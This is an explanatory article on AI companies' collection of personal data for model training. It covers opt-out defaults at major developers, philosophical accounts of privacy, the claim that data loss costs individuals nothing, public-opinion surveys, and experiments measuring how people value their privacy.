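# Public attitudes to AI data collection, and whether privacy loss costs individuals anything

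## What AI companies collect and the claim that it costs individuals nothing

AI data collection is the gathering of text, images and other records by or about people to build and run artificial intelligence systems. Most of the dispute concerns large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and then produce new text. The records a model learns from are called its training data. Much of this data contains personal information, because people write about themselves and each other, and the companies building the models seldom ask them before using it.

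AI data collection affects a large share of the world's population. More than 900 million people use OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). Training data also includes web pages that mention people who have never used a chatbot. Many people dislike this data collection but keep using the products. Some observers therefore make the no-cost claim, that AI data collection leaves the people whose data is taken no worse off.

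### Four routes to the developer

Scraping is the automated copying of web pages by programs called crawlers, or bots, which store the content in a structured form that other software can use. Bots have crawled the web since the early 1990s, according to *The Great Scrape* (2025) by the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog. Site owners often welcomed search engines' bots because indexing helped people find their pages. Crawlers that gather training data don't offer that benefit. Owners can post a text file, robots.txt, asking bots to stay away, and many bots comply, but nothing in law or technology forces them to.

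Large-scale scraping mostly misses pages behind passwords and paywalls, but not open social media profiles. Clearview AI, a start-up, scraped more than three billion images to build a facial recognition tool that police forces around the world adopted. Solove and Hartzog point out that lawsuits over scraping are mostly fights between companies about property and contract, in which the people described in the data rarely have a say. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) largely covers publicly available personal data, while California's privacy statute excludes most of it.

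Platforms already hold what their users post, so they do not need a crawler to collect it. Meta states that it trains on posts, photos and captions shared on its products, though not on private messages. Microsoft lists data from its search engine Bing, its news site MSN and users' interactions with its advertisements. Both statements come from company documents collected for *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a Stanford University paper by King, Klyman and colleagues (2025). Platforms can also sell outsiders access to their data. Google has reportedly licensed data from the discussion site Reddit, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI acknowledge buying data licences from third parties.

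Chatbot conversations are a newer and more intimate source of data. A chat can include uploaded files, photographs and voice recordings, and it tends to include the reasons behind a fact as well as the fact itself. In an example from King and colleagues, a conversation might reveal that someone caught HIV from intravenous drug use, where a form might record only that they have the virus.

AI companies also collect data from accounts and devices that a user links to an assistant. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) covers data from connected services, precise location if the user shares it, and browsing data from the company's in-app browser. A user who connects a phone's address book also shares the details of people who have no account. OpenAI counts data from connected services as "Content", the category it may train on, but lists address books under another heading.

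According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the company, which makes the chatbot Claude, does not train its models on raw files from a linked service such as Google Drive unless the user copies them into the chat. It can train on data gathered through Claude for Chrome, which works inside the web browser.

### One message, followed through

Suppose a man with a free ChatGPT account writes that his mother has just learned she has diabetes, names the town where she lives, and asks for a week of dinners she can eat.

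OpenAI stores the text under his account, along with his internet address, the time and the device he used. The conversation stays until he deletes it, and the company then removes it within 30 days, with exceptions for legal, safety and security reasons. Deletion also does not remove material that OpenAI has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account, an exception that matters for training. If the man later opts out of training, his choice applies only to new conversations.

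The message may also affect which advertisements he sees. OpenAI personalises advertisements for users of its free and cheapest plans, depending on their settings. In Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations*, Jennifer King, who led the work, describes a similar hypothetical case that she considers realistic. Someone asks for heart-friendly recipes, the system classes that person as medically vulnerable, advertisements for medicines follow, and the information might eventually reach an insurer. OpenAI says it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about its users.

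A person may read the message. Cox reported in September 2026, from leaked internal documents, that hundreds of contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real prompts and sometimes see whole conversations. They do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information beforehand, but it concedes that sensitive details can get through. These might include a diagnosis or the name of a town. One person who worked with the prompts doubted that users imagine a contractor analysing their chats. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, and Google warns users of its chatbot Gemini not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see. In Europe, the company that collects the data has the duty to tell users, under a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) mentions the ruling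 alongside the news of the contractors.

The developer then trains the model on an immense body of text. Software feeds the model each passage piece by piece, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make the right continuation more likely. The developer uses reviewers' ratings differently, training the model to produce the sort of reply that reviewers scored well. After training, the man's message ordinarily remains only as a tiny shift in weights that countless other passages have also shifted, not as a file inside the model.

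In most cases, nobody could recognise the original data in a model's later output. The next person who asks for low-sugar dinners may get a marginally better answer. But sometimes a model stores particular training passages closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. King and colleagues cite studies in which models repeated personal data, sometimes by accident and sometimes under deliberate attack. They add that nobody can in practice isolate the effect of any single piece of training data on a model. The mother has not agreed to any of this and may not know that ChatGPT was involved.

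### What the companies do unless told otherwise

Under an opt-out default, a company uses a person's data unless that person finds the control and refuses. Whether the company trains on the man's message depends mostly on this default.

The fullest comparison is a Stanford study by King and colleagues, who examined 28 documents from six US developers that together hold, by some estimates, nearly 90 per cent of the American chatbot market. The documents were the main privacy policies as they stood in May 2025, plus the sub-policies and help pages linked from them. Team members coded each document by hand, and a colleague checked the coding. They concluded that all six developers "appear to" train on users' chats by default. They hedged because Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the finding for Amazon rests on a notice inside its Nova chatbot.

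| Developer | Trains on chats by default | Clear way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely | Trains on data from its other products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | Not specified |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

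These codings come from King and colleagues, with Anthropic's entry updated for its 2025 policy change. They simplify what the companies do in practice. The researchers list Google as offering an opt-out in their table, but write in their discussion that neither Google nor Meta gave users a clear way to opt out. A company coded "No" under indefinite storage may still keep chats for years. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and for three years if a human reviewer had handled them.

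Developers typically leave enterprise customers' data out of training unless the customer opts in, whereas ordinary users have to look for that protection themselves. King and colleagues note that most people leave defaults alone, especially when the setting governs something they cannot see. The researchers also object to the label on OpenAI's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", because they think it makes refusing feel selfish.

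Anthropic used to be the exception, training on consumer chats only where the user had explicitly agreed. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on August 28, ended that practice. New users would choose whether to allow training when they signed up. Existing users were asked in a pop-up window, and after October 8 they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic would keep chats for five years if the user allowed training and for 30 days if the user refused. The change applied to new and resumed conversations on the Free, Pro and Max plans, but not to commercial services.

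Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes in companies' terms, called it a move from opt-in to opt-out. That description fits the written policy better, because the clause, as reproduced by the tracking service ConductAtlas, permits training "unless you opt out through your account settings". Even after a user opts out, Anthropic may still use conversations that its systems flag for safety review and those that users report through the feedback buttons.

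The default has not changed back. Anthropic's own log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, runs to July 8, 2026, and its 2026 additions concern connected apps, health data, identity checks and research studies. Users can still control whether their chats are used for training, and incognito conversations are excluded whatever the setting. The more visible changes of 2026 concerned storage for organisations and did not affect consumers' chats. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company began in June to hold prompts and replies from its most capable models for 30 days for safety purposes, even for organisations that had arranged for no storage. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported that the company eased this policy in November by letting enterprise customers keep that material on their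 own servers.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), last updated in March, the company may train on what individuals type or upload unless they opt out, but does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. Opting out inside ChatGPT does not cover Sora, the company's video service, but a request through the separate privacy portal covers both. OpenAI does not train on Temporary Chats. Its privacy policy of September 10, 2026 keeps the same arrangement.

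Press guides from that month suggest the wider pattern has held since the Stanford study. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as tools that collect conversations to improve their responses. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots still train on consumer conversations by default.

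### What it means to lose privacy

Whether the man or his mother has lost any privacy depends on what privacy is, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about that.

On the control account, privacy is a person's control over information about them. Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), the best-known modern statement of this view, describes privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and how much others learn about them. If a company copies a woman's posts without asking, she has lost some of that control, even if no one ever reads the copy.

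On the narrower access account, a person loses privacy only when someone learns the information. Kevin Macnish defended a view of this kind in 2018, in a discussion of mass government surveillance. On this view, the mother loses no privacy while the message about her diabetes is stored on a server, but she loses some when a contractor opens it and can tell whom it is about.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out at length in *Privacy in Context* (2010), holds that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her illness but not to tell her employer, though in both cases someone new learns the same fact. For AI training, the question is whether those norms allow a family matter, typed into a chatbot to get a recipe, to reach the company's reviewers and its next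 model.

A second distinction, between cost, harm and wrong, applies to all three accounts. A tenant might agree to let her landlord show the flat to visitors every Saturday in exchange for a lower rent. Losing her quiet Saturdays is a cost, but the saving is worth more to her, so on balance she is no worse off and the landlord has not harmed her. If he instead lets himself in without her agreement while she is away, looks around, touches nothing and leaves, he has wronged her by violating her right to keep him out. She never finds out, and it is hard to say how she is worse off. If he also leaves the door unlocked and a thief takes her laptop, he has harmed her as well.

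Despite its name, the no-cost claim is about harm. According to the claim, users may give something up, but nobody ends up worse off as a result. Someone could accept this and still think, given the tenant example, that companies wrong people by taking their data without permission.

### The claim in five premises

No single author has argued in full that AI data collection costs individuals nothing. The strongest version of the claim combines arguments from several authors, most of whom were writing about something other than AI training and some of whom would reject the conclusion.

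1. People's choices show that they value their data little. Opting out is usually free, and the news has covered the practice for years, yet people go on confiding in chatbots and leave the settings as they found them. Economists call what choices show about a person's values revealed preference, and they often trust it over what people tell a pollster. Eric Goldman, a law professor, argued along these lines in "The Privacy Hoax" (2002), an article about online shopping and advertising.

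2. No person reads the data in training. A model adjusts its weights without understanding, curiosity or gossip, so nobody comes to know anything about the man's mother. Richard Posner, then a US federal judge, argued in 2005 that collection by machines does not in itself invade privacy, and the same thought supports proposals to regulate only what models put out. The premise leans heavily on the access account.

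3. One person's data adds almost nothing, and using it takes nothing away. Remove one user's chats from the training data and the model would perform just as well. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that individual creators and publishers tend to overestimate what their particular content is worth to AI developers. The other half of the premise is that data is non-rival, meaning that one party can use it without leaving less for others, a property that the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti analysed in "Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data" (2020). They supply the concept and do not defend the no-cost claim; their own model favours giving consumers ownership of their data.

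4. Few people can point to an injury. After years of scraping and chat collection, hardly any of the hundreds of millions of people involved can name a job, a sum of money or a friendship that they lost because a model trained on their words. Thomas Lenard and Paul Rubin made the general form of this argument in "In Defense of Data" (2009). They found little evidence that the lawful commercial use of personal information harmed consumers, and warned that restricting it would cost them real benefits.

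5. Whatever loss remains is too small to count. Perhaps each user does lose something, a flicker of unease or a tiny added risk. Set against a useful and often free product, the argument runs, a loss of that size is a trifle, and a trifle multiplied by a billion people is still a trifle to each of them. Lawyers have an old maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. In moral philosophy the nearest relative is Frances Kamm's idea of irrelevant utilities, from *Morality, Mortality* (1993): when lives are at stake, the chance to cure someone's sore throat as well should not decide whom to save. Kamm was writing about rescue and scarce medicine. Carrying the idea over to data takes a further step, because in AI training the small losses do not compete with anyone's life.

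## What people say about AI and their personal data

The claim that losing privacy does individuals no harm starts from what people do. In polls, large majorities in the United States say they expect AI to make their personal information less safe, and large majorities in Europe object to companies training AI on personal data without permission. A person can hold either opinion without the other, and most surveys ask only about the first.

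### Expecting less privacy

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults that Pew Research Center conducted between February 17 and 23, 2026. Pew is a non-partisan American research organisation funded mainly by the Pew Charitable Trusts. The survey asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) will make your personal information" more secure or less secure. Seventy-one per cent answered less secure, 3 per cent answered more secure, and 10 per cent thought it would not make much difference. The other 16 per cent were not sure.

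Respondents to Pew's survey could avoid a negative answer by choosing "not sure" or "will not make much difference." Pew also rotated the order of the two main answers so that neither always came first.

About half of the sample, 2,502 people, did not use chatbots. Pew asked them how much each of five possible reasons mattered. Concern about how their personal information would be used was a major reason for 54 per cent and a minor reason for 24 per cent. Only lack of interest was a major reason for more people, at 60 per cent. Privacy concern was therefore a major reason why a little over a quarter of all American adults did not use chatbots. Respondents could name several reasons, so many of these people might never have used a chatbot anyway. But anyone who would have found one useful and avoided it out of worry has given up something of value, and researchers who study only users will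 miss that loss.

A second American survey, a few months later, gave almost the same result. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania questioned 1,320 US adults from June 16 to July 19, again using a panel built on random sampling. Asked what type of impact AI would have on "Personal privacy and data security" over the next ten years, 69 per cent expected a negative one, including 45 per cent who expected a very negative one, and 6 per cent expected a positive one. None of the 13 areas that the centre covered in two surveys that year, including jobs and children's safety online, had a wider gap between negative and positive answers.

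The Annenberg figures also show that this opinion depends little on experience with AI. Heavy users think better of AI on most subjects. Only 29 per cent of them expected its overall effect on the United States to be negative, against 54 per cent of people who had not used it in the past month. But the two groups barely differed on privacy, where 69 and 68 per cent expected a negative impact. Heavy users held this view less strongly, with 39 per cent expecting a very negative impact compared with 51 per cent of non-users. Party made a modest difference, with 74 per cent of Democrats and 65 per cent of Republicans expecting a negative impact on privacy.

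Outside the United States, pollsters have more often asked about trust. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI data from a Stanford University institute, includes a survey by the polling company Ipsos of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted between March 21 and April 4, 2025. About 48 per cent agreed with the statement "I trust that companies that use artificial intelligence will protect my personal data". Yet 59 per cent said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, so some people who like the products do not trust the companies with their data.

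Britons are more distrustful than people in most countries. In 2026, 37 per cent of them trusted companies using AI to protect their personal data, against an average of 47 per cent across 32 countries, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* identifies privacy and trust as particular concerns, although half of Britons use AI every week.

### Permission to train

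None of these questions mentions AI training, but a YouGov poll published on December 2, 2026 asked about it. *YouGov poll shows overwhelming majority of Europeans do not want Big Tech* (Palstra, 2026) announced the results on behalf of People vs Big Tech, the campaign group that commissioned the poll. YouGov surveyed between 1,002 and 1,123 adults online in each of France, Germany, Italy, Ireland, Spain and Poland from November 11 to 18. Depending on the country, 73 to 87 per cent opposed technology companies training AI on personal data without first asking permission, even if people could opt out afterwards, and 52 to 72 per cent did not trust companies such as Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to protect their data when developing AI.

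The group timed the poll to influence the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital rules that the European Commission proposed in 2025. Part of the package concerns the GDPR, which requires companies to have a legal ground for using personal data. One ground is consent, and another is "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without asking for consent if its reasons are not outweighed by the interests and rights of the people concerned, who may object. Palstra says the proposal would recognise developing and operating AI systems as a legitimate interest. Companies could then use posts, photos, location data and voice recordings without explicit consent. The European Parliament is still negotiating the text, and its committees expect to vote in 2027.

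How much the proposal would change is disputed. The campaign's director, Ava Lee, calls the plan "the biggest data grab in history" and says that such use of data has been illegal until now. On that view, the Omnibus would remove a protection that people have today. Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026) reports that Meta already argues that legitimate interest allows it to train on Europeans' public posts, and describes the proposal as writing that argument into law. If Meta is right, the Omnibus would mostly settle a legal question in the companies' favour.

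People vs Big Tech, which opposes the proposal, chose what to ask. Its press release summarises the question without printing it, gives a range instead of each country's result, and offers the full tables on request. This does not make the figures wrong, and different wording would be unlikely to turn opposition of 73 per cent or more into support. But the figures only show views on a principle. They do not show how many respondents had heard of the Digital Omnibus, or how respondents would weigh the principle against any benefits the proposal's supporters promise.

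Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, put a similar question to 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry. They asked whether AI companies "should be able to train models on publicly available data", such as social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". Respondents answered on a five-point scale. Among the public respondents, 90 per cent were against and 4 per cent in favour. Among the practitioners, 64 per cent were against and 31 per cent in favour.

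The researchers suggest that practitioners find it slow and expensive to obtain permission, and may advance their careers by building products faster. Members of the public may see their own jobs under threat and doubt that better AI products make up for unpaid use of people's work. The survey did not test these explanations. Loakman and Lin discuss the result as a view about copyright, but they did not mention copyright in their question, so a respondent might have been thinking of a novelist's book, a family photograph or both.

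The 90 per cent figure is probably too high for the general population. In 2025, Loakman and Lin surveyed people recruited through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people trade survey answers. Of their public respondents, 77 per cent took a negative view of AI's long-term effect on society, whereas 40 per cent of Pew's representative sample expected a negative effect over the next 20 years. The practitioners' answers may be more informative, because practitioners know how training works and have most to gain from easy access to data. Nearly two thirds of them still objected, though this share is a rough estimate because there were only 76 practitioners and they were not randomly sampled.

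### An experiment with 30 scenarios each

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) varied the situations they asked people about, so they could see which details people mind. A poll question can't show this because it gives everyone the same situation. The team, based mainly at the University of Washington, recruited 300 American ChatGPT users through an online research panel. They based the study on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which predicts that users' judgements will depend on who receives a conversation, for what purpose and on what conditions.

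Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which somebody had received their ChatGPT conversations. A computer filled in seven details at random:

- the recipient, such as a hospital, an insurance company, a university researcher or a big technology company
- the recipient's location, which was the United States, the European Union or China
- the purpose, such as training future AI models, personalising advertising or fighting terrorism
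- which conversations the recipient got, for example all of them or only those about health
- whether the user had been asked for consent beforehand, told about the collection, or not told
- whether the conversations were anonymised
- whether identifying details were removed

In one possible scenario, an insurance company in China receives a user's chats about work, without the user's knowledge, to train future models. The seven details can be combined in more than 10,000 ways. Participants rated each scenario they saw from 0 to 100 on how appropriate the use of their data was, and again on how much it would concern them. Tran and colleagues used the 9,000 ratings of each kind to estimate the separate effect of each detail.

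The table shows how much the average rating shifted when one detail changed and the others stayed the same. Asterisks mark statistically significant shifts.

| Change to the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User not told, instead of asked for consent | −4.2* | +2.4* |
| User told, instead of asked for consent | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Identifying details left in, instead of removed | −2.0* | +2.3* |
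| Chats not anonymised, instead of anonymised | −1.4* | +1.1 |
| Recipient a big technology company, instead of a hospital | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Purpose training future AI models, instead of improving users' experience | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Purpose personalising advertising, instead of improving users' experience | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Only chats about health, instead of all chats | −0.4 | +1.3 |

Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details affected people's judgements. The recipient, purpose, location and type of conversation had no detectable effect, although the researchers had expected insurers, technology companies and foreign recipients to cause more concern. They had also expected people with stronger privacy worries to react more sharply when nobody had asked for consent, but found no evidence that they did.

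Even the effects that the researchers did find, shifts of two or four points, are small compared with the variation in individual ratings. Ratings averaged 38 for appropriateness and 67 for concern, and varied by about 31 points in either direction. The safeguards did not make the sharing acceptable either. When a hospital in the United States received the chats to improve users' experience, after asking for consent, anonymising the text and removing identifying details, the model's estimate for appropriateness was still only about 41, below the neutral midpoint of 50.

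Tran and colleagues conclude that what mattered most to participants was being asked in advance and having personal information removed. Their figures don't fully support the first point, because scenarios in which the user was merely told about the collection scored almost the same as those in which the user was asked. Keeping the collection secret did lower the ratings. The scenarios also left out whether users who were asked for consent had given it, which may have blurred the difference between being asked and being told.

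Under an opt-out default, a company tells its users about its training policy, or at least tries to, and lets them opt out. The experiment suggests that users might mind this hardly more than being asked for permission, but the YouGov poll suggests that large majorities mind it a good deal. YouGov asked about a single practice and spelled out that permission was missing, while in the experiment consent was one of seven details in a paragraph that changed 30 times. People may care more about permission when a question draws their attention to it, or the experiment's participants may have grown tired and read the later scenarios carelessly.

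Fatigue could also help explain why the recipient and purpose made no difference. Random assignment produces some odd scenarios, such as a hospital in China collecting chats about someone's social life to fight terrorism, and participants who find the details implausible may stop paying attention to them. Still, the study was large enough to rule out a strong effect on average. If people had judged a technology company more harshly than a hospital by five points or more, the study would very probably have detected it. The researchers suggest that users may see any sharing of their chats as a problem, regardless of who receives them or why. Every scenario involved giving conversations to a recipient, whereas in the most common case OpenAI trains its own model on chats it already holds.

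### Sensitive chats and a $200 offer

When asked directly, 82 per cent of the same participants classed chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Participants ranked these conversations as more sensitive than emails and social media posts, less sensitive than texts and phone calls, and about as sensitive as a record of the websites they had visited. On average, they disagreed that their chats with bots like ChatGPT would stay private.

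Many had nonetheless used ChatGPT to discuss subjects that people tend to keep private. Forty-seven per cent had discussed health or wellness, 35 per cent personal finances, 27 per cent mental health, 21 per cent personal relationships and 13 per cent legal questions. An opinion survey cannot settle why people confide in a service they do not trust, because that is a question about behaviour.

Tran and colleagues asked whether participants would give a chatbot more access to their personal data in return for a premium subscription described as worth $200 a month. On a scale where 50 was neutral, average willingness was 37 for search history, 27 for access to their device and 25 for email. The researchers write that respondents "uniformly rejected" the trade, which is true of these three averages, but the answers varied enough that some participants were clearly willing. On average, participants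 were willing to share their chatbot history, which scored 61.

The premium plan made little difference to people's willingness to share their data. Average willingness to share email was 17 when the researchers offered only more personalised replies, and 25 with the premium plan. For search history, it rose from 35 to 37.

A $200-a-month subscription may be worth far less than that to someone who has no use for it, so this result does not show that people value their email at more than $200 a month. Seventy-two per cent of the participants used the free version of ChatGPT, and only 2 per cent had the $200 plan. Nobody received a subscription or gave up any data, so the answers are weaker evidence than choices made with real money. The researchers added these questions after registering their study plan, and they caution that the results have not passed the stricter test applied to registered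 predictions.

### What such answers can show

Surveys may misjudge how much people worry about AI and their personal data, because those who agree to take part may differ from those who don't. Pew recruits at random, but its cumulative response rate is only about 3 per cent: 12 per cent responded to the recruitment surveys, 74 per cent of those invited then joined the panel, 40 per cent of the joiners were still active by February 2026, and 87 per cent of the active members whom Pew sampled completed the survey. Pew weights its results so that the sample resembles the population, but it cannot easily weight for an attitude such as guardedness about personal information. Very guarded people have good reason to avoid pollsters, so Pew may well understate the worry. Open online surveys like Loakman and Lin's more likely overstate it, because people with a grievance against AI are keen to take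 part.

Pollsters can also create some of the concern they measure. Few people think much about training data, so they may form an opinion only when asked. Participants in Tran and colleagues' survey first rated statements such as "online companies collect too much information". They then read 30 scenarios about somebody getting hold of their chats, and classified chatbot conversations as sensitive or not only at the end. That order may have raised the figure of 82 per cent. This explanation is weaker for the Pew and Annenberg questions, which came among others about AI in general.

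Wording affects the permission questions more than the security questions. Both YouGov's question and Loakman and Lin's describe training as happening without permission or consent, and neither mentions anything people get in return, such as a free chatbot or a better one. Pollsters can also tilt a question the other way. In a survey by Ipsos and Google, included in Stanford HAI's report, 58 per cent of respondents chose advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI, while 41 per cent chose protecting industries through regulation. That survey was not about personal data, but it suggests that support for limits on AI depends partly on the alternative offered. A poll that mentioned both the missing permission and the benefits would be fairer, and would probably find less opposition than 73 to 87 per cent.

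Ipsos asked about "companies that use artificial intelligence", which could include a bank or a supermarket, while YouGov named four large technology companies. Some of the distrust YouGov found may therefore be specific to those firms.

Limited knowledge is another reason for caution. In Pew's survey, 48 per cent of adults had heard a lot about AI and another 48 per cent only a little. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) found many neutral and "do not know" answers about governments' use of AI, which it suggests may reflect a lack of information or experience. Fewer people were unsure about personal data, with 16 per cent in Pew's survey and 8 per cent in Annenberg's. People may have firmer views on this subject, or they may find it easy to answer from a general dislike of data collection.

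Some evidence favours the first reading. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer. Their answers about AI's overall effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two interviews, where 1 would mean that respondents ranked in the same order both times. Their answers to a factual question, how often they used AI, correlated at 0.66. Opinions about AI were thus about as steady as people's accounts of their own habits. The centre did not repeat the privacy question, so this evidence is only indirect. Most of the practitioners in Loakman and Lin's survey also object to training without consent, and ignorance cannot explain their objection.

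The most common mistake is to treat fear about security as an objection to training. Someone who told Pew that AI would make their information less secure may have been expecting harm from criminals using AI to break into bank accounts, a leak at a chatbot company, or fake videos. That person might not mind if OpenAI trained a model on their recipes. Another person might be confident that OpenAI will never leak anything and still feel wronged because it didn't ask before using their data.

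Neither answer shows that anyone is worse off. The 71 per cent of people who predict harm could be mistaken, and training on people's data without permission could wrong them without harming them. But the objections to training without permission do not depend on a prediction of harm, so evidence that training is safe would not answer them.

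## What people would pay to keep data private or accept to give it up

People can object to data collection in a survey without giving anything up, so surveys reveal little about how much privacy matters to them compared with other things they want. Economists try to measure this by finding out how much money people would pay to keep data private or accept to give it up. The first premise of the no-cost claim is that people value their data little, in which case these sums should be small. Researchers have found sums ranging from a few cents to $80 a month, partly because they asked about different data and in different ways.

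### Four ways to find a price

The simplest method is to ask people directly, as Tran and colleagues did with their offer of a $200 subscription. Such surveys are cheap to run and can cover any kind of data, but respondents don't have to pay anything or give up any data.

In 2005, Huberman, Adar and Fine ran an auction that used real money to buy information about people's weight. Each person named the smallest sum they would take to reveal it, and the lowest bidder sold at the second-lowest bid. A person's bid affected whether they sold but not the price they received, so they gained nothing by exaggerating. Heavier people asked for more. A common variant, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, replaces the rival bidders with a computer that draws an offer at random. Anyone who named a price at or below the offer sells for the amount offered.

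In a choice experiment, people pick between versions of a product that differ in price and in privacy. Researchers infer how much people value privacy from how much more they will pay for the more private version, rather than asking them directly.

The fourth method is to observe what people buy. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) describes an experiment in which participants paid somewhat more to buy from online shops with better privacy protection, but only when the researchers displayed the privacy information prominently. The premium was about $0.60 for sensitive products.

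*Comparing Hypothetical and Realistic Privacy Valuations* (Tan, Sharif and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people exaggerate the value of their data when no money is at stake, as many researchers suspect. The study described a market in personal data to 434 people. Some believed the market was real and would pay them, while others knew it was hypothetical. They priced seven items, including their age, phone number and home address, for six kinds of buyer. Prices were generally not significantly higher in the hypothetical groups than in the others. The amounts varied greatly from person to person, but the groups ranked the items in much the same order.

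*Putting a Price Tag on Personal Information*, a review of 37 publications, found that valuations differ enormously with the method and the setting.

### Why the two prices diverge

Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay to protect their data, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to give it up. If a chatbot company already trains on a woman's chats and offers to stop for a fee, the highest fee she would agree to is her willingness to pay. If the company instead needs her permission and offers to buy it, the lowest payment she would agree to is her willingness to accept. Both amounts measure the value to her of keeping her chats out of training.

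Acquisti and colleagues write a person's wellbeing as u(w, p), where w is money and p is privacy. With p⁺ for more privacy and p⁻ for less, the definitions are:

u(w − WTP, p⁺) = u(w, p⁻)

u(w + WTA, p⁻) = u(w, p⁺)

Each equation gives the amount of money that leaves the person exactly as well off as before. The two amounts can differ, because someone who starts with both the money and the privacy is slightly richer and may value privacy a little more. But standard theory predicts that the difference is trivial when the amounts are small.

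In experiments with ordinary private goods, willingness to accept averages about three times willingness to pay. The best-supported explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. It makes people reluctant both to spend money on privacy and to give up privacy for money.

Shane Frederick, a marketing professor at Yale, suggested another explanation to Acquisti and colleagues. Sellers may name a high price to signal that their dignity is not for sale, while buyers may offer a low one because they refuse to accept that they were entitled to only a moderate level of privacy. If Frederick is right, both prices are partly protests, and neither is a good measure of what privacy is worth to them.

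*How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (Winegar and Sunstein, 2019), a survey of 2,416 Americans, found the widest gap between what people would pay to keep data private and what they would demand to allow access to it. The median respondent would pay $5 a month but demand $80. That ratio is 16 to 1, while studies of other goods often find about 2 to 1. People also demanded significantly more when the researchers mentioned health data than when they mentioned demographic data.

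Winegar and Sunstein argue that neither what people would pay to keep their data private nor what they would accept to give it up is a reliable guide to how much better or worse off they would be. In their view, people know too little about what happens to their data and are too subject to behavioural biases. They advise policymakers to give both measures little or no attention unless somebody first takes steps to correct those problems.

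Economists also can't reliably work out what people would accept to give up their data by multiplying what they would pay to protect it. *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2017) used real incentives with a representative sample of 3,000 US adults. It found that what people would pay for a lottery was barely correlated with what they would accept to give up the same lottery. The study was about lotteries, whose possible outcomes are much clearer than those of giving up data.

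### The gift-card experiment

Acquisti and colleagues used real money to test the gap between what people would pay to keep data private and what they would accept to give it up. Over three weekend days at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh, research assistants offered women entering two clothing shops a gift card for completing a short survey. The survey was a decoy, and the researchers wanted to know whether each of the 349 participants would end up with a $10 card whose purchases nobody would link to her name or a $12 card whose purchases the researchers would link to it.

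Some women received one card and could swap it for the other, while others chose between the two from the start. Both bins of cards were within arm's reach, so swapping took almost no effort.

| How the shopper met the choice | Ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Already held the anonymous $10 card | 52.1% |
| Chose between them, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Chose between them, identified card described first | 26.7% |
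| Already held the identified $12 card | 9.7% |

About half of the women who started with anonymity refused to sell it for $2, while fewer than one in ten of those who started without it would buy it for $2. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because 95.7 per cent of a fifth group took the anonymous card when it was also the more valuable one. The order of description had a weaker effect, which fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

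The researchers also calculated that willingness to accept was 5.47 times willingness to pay, compared with 2.92 for ordinary goods. The figure is rough because they assumed that every woman who gave up her anonymity valued it at nothing and that every woman who kept it valued it at exactly $2. The $2 cancels out, so the ratio is the share of women who kept the anonymous card divided by the share who swapped for it. The experiment shows that the starting point had a large effect, but not that the gap is nearly twice as wide for privacy as for other goods.

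An earlier laboratory study, *When 25 Cents is too much* (Grossklags and Acquisti, 2007), found the same pattern. Most participants preferred even very small sums to protecting their data, yet on average they asked far more to sell it than they would pay to protect it. In a manuscript version of the gift-card paper, Acquisti and colleagues report similar effects in online experiments they ran.

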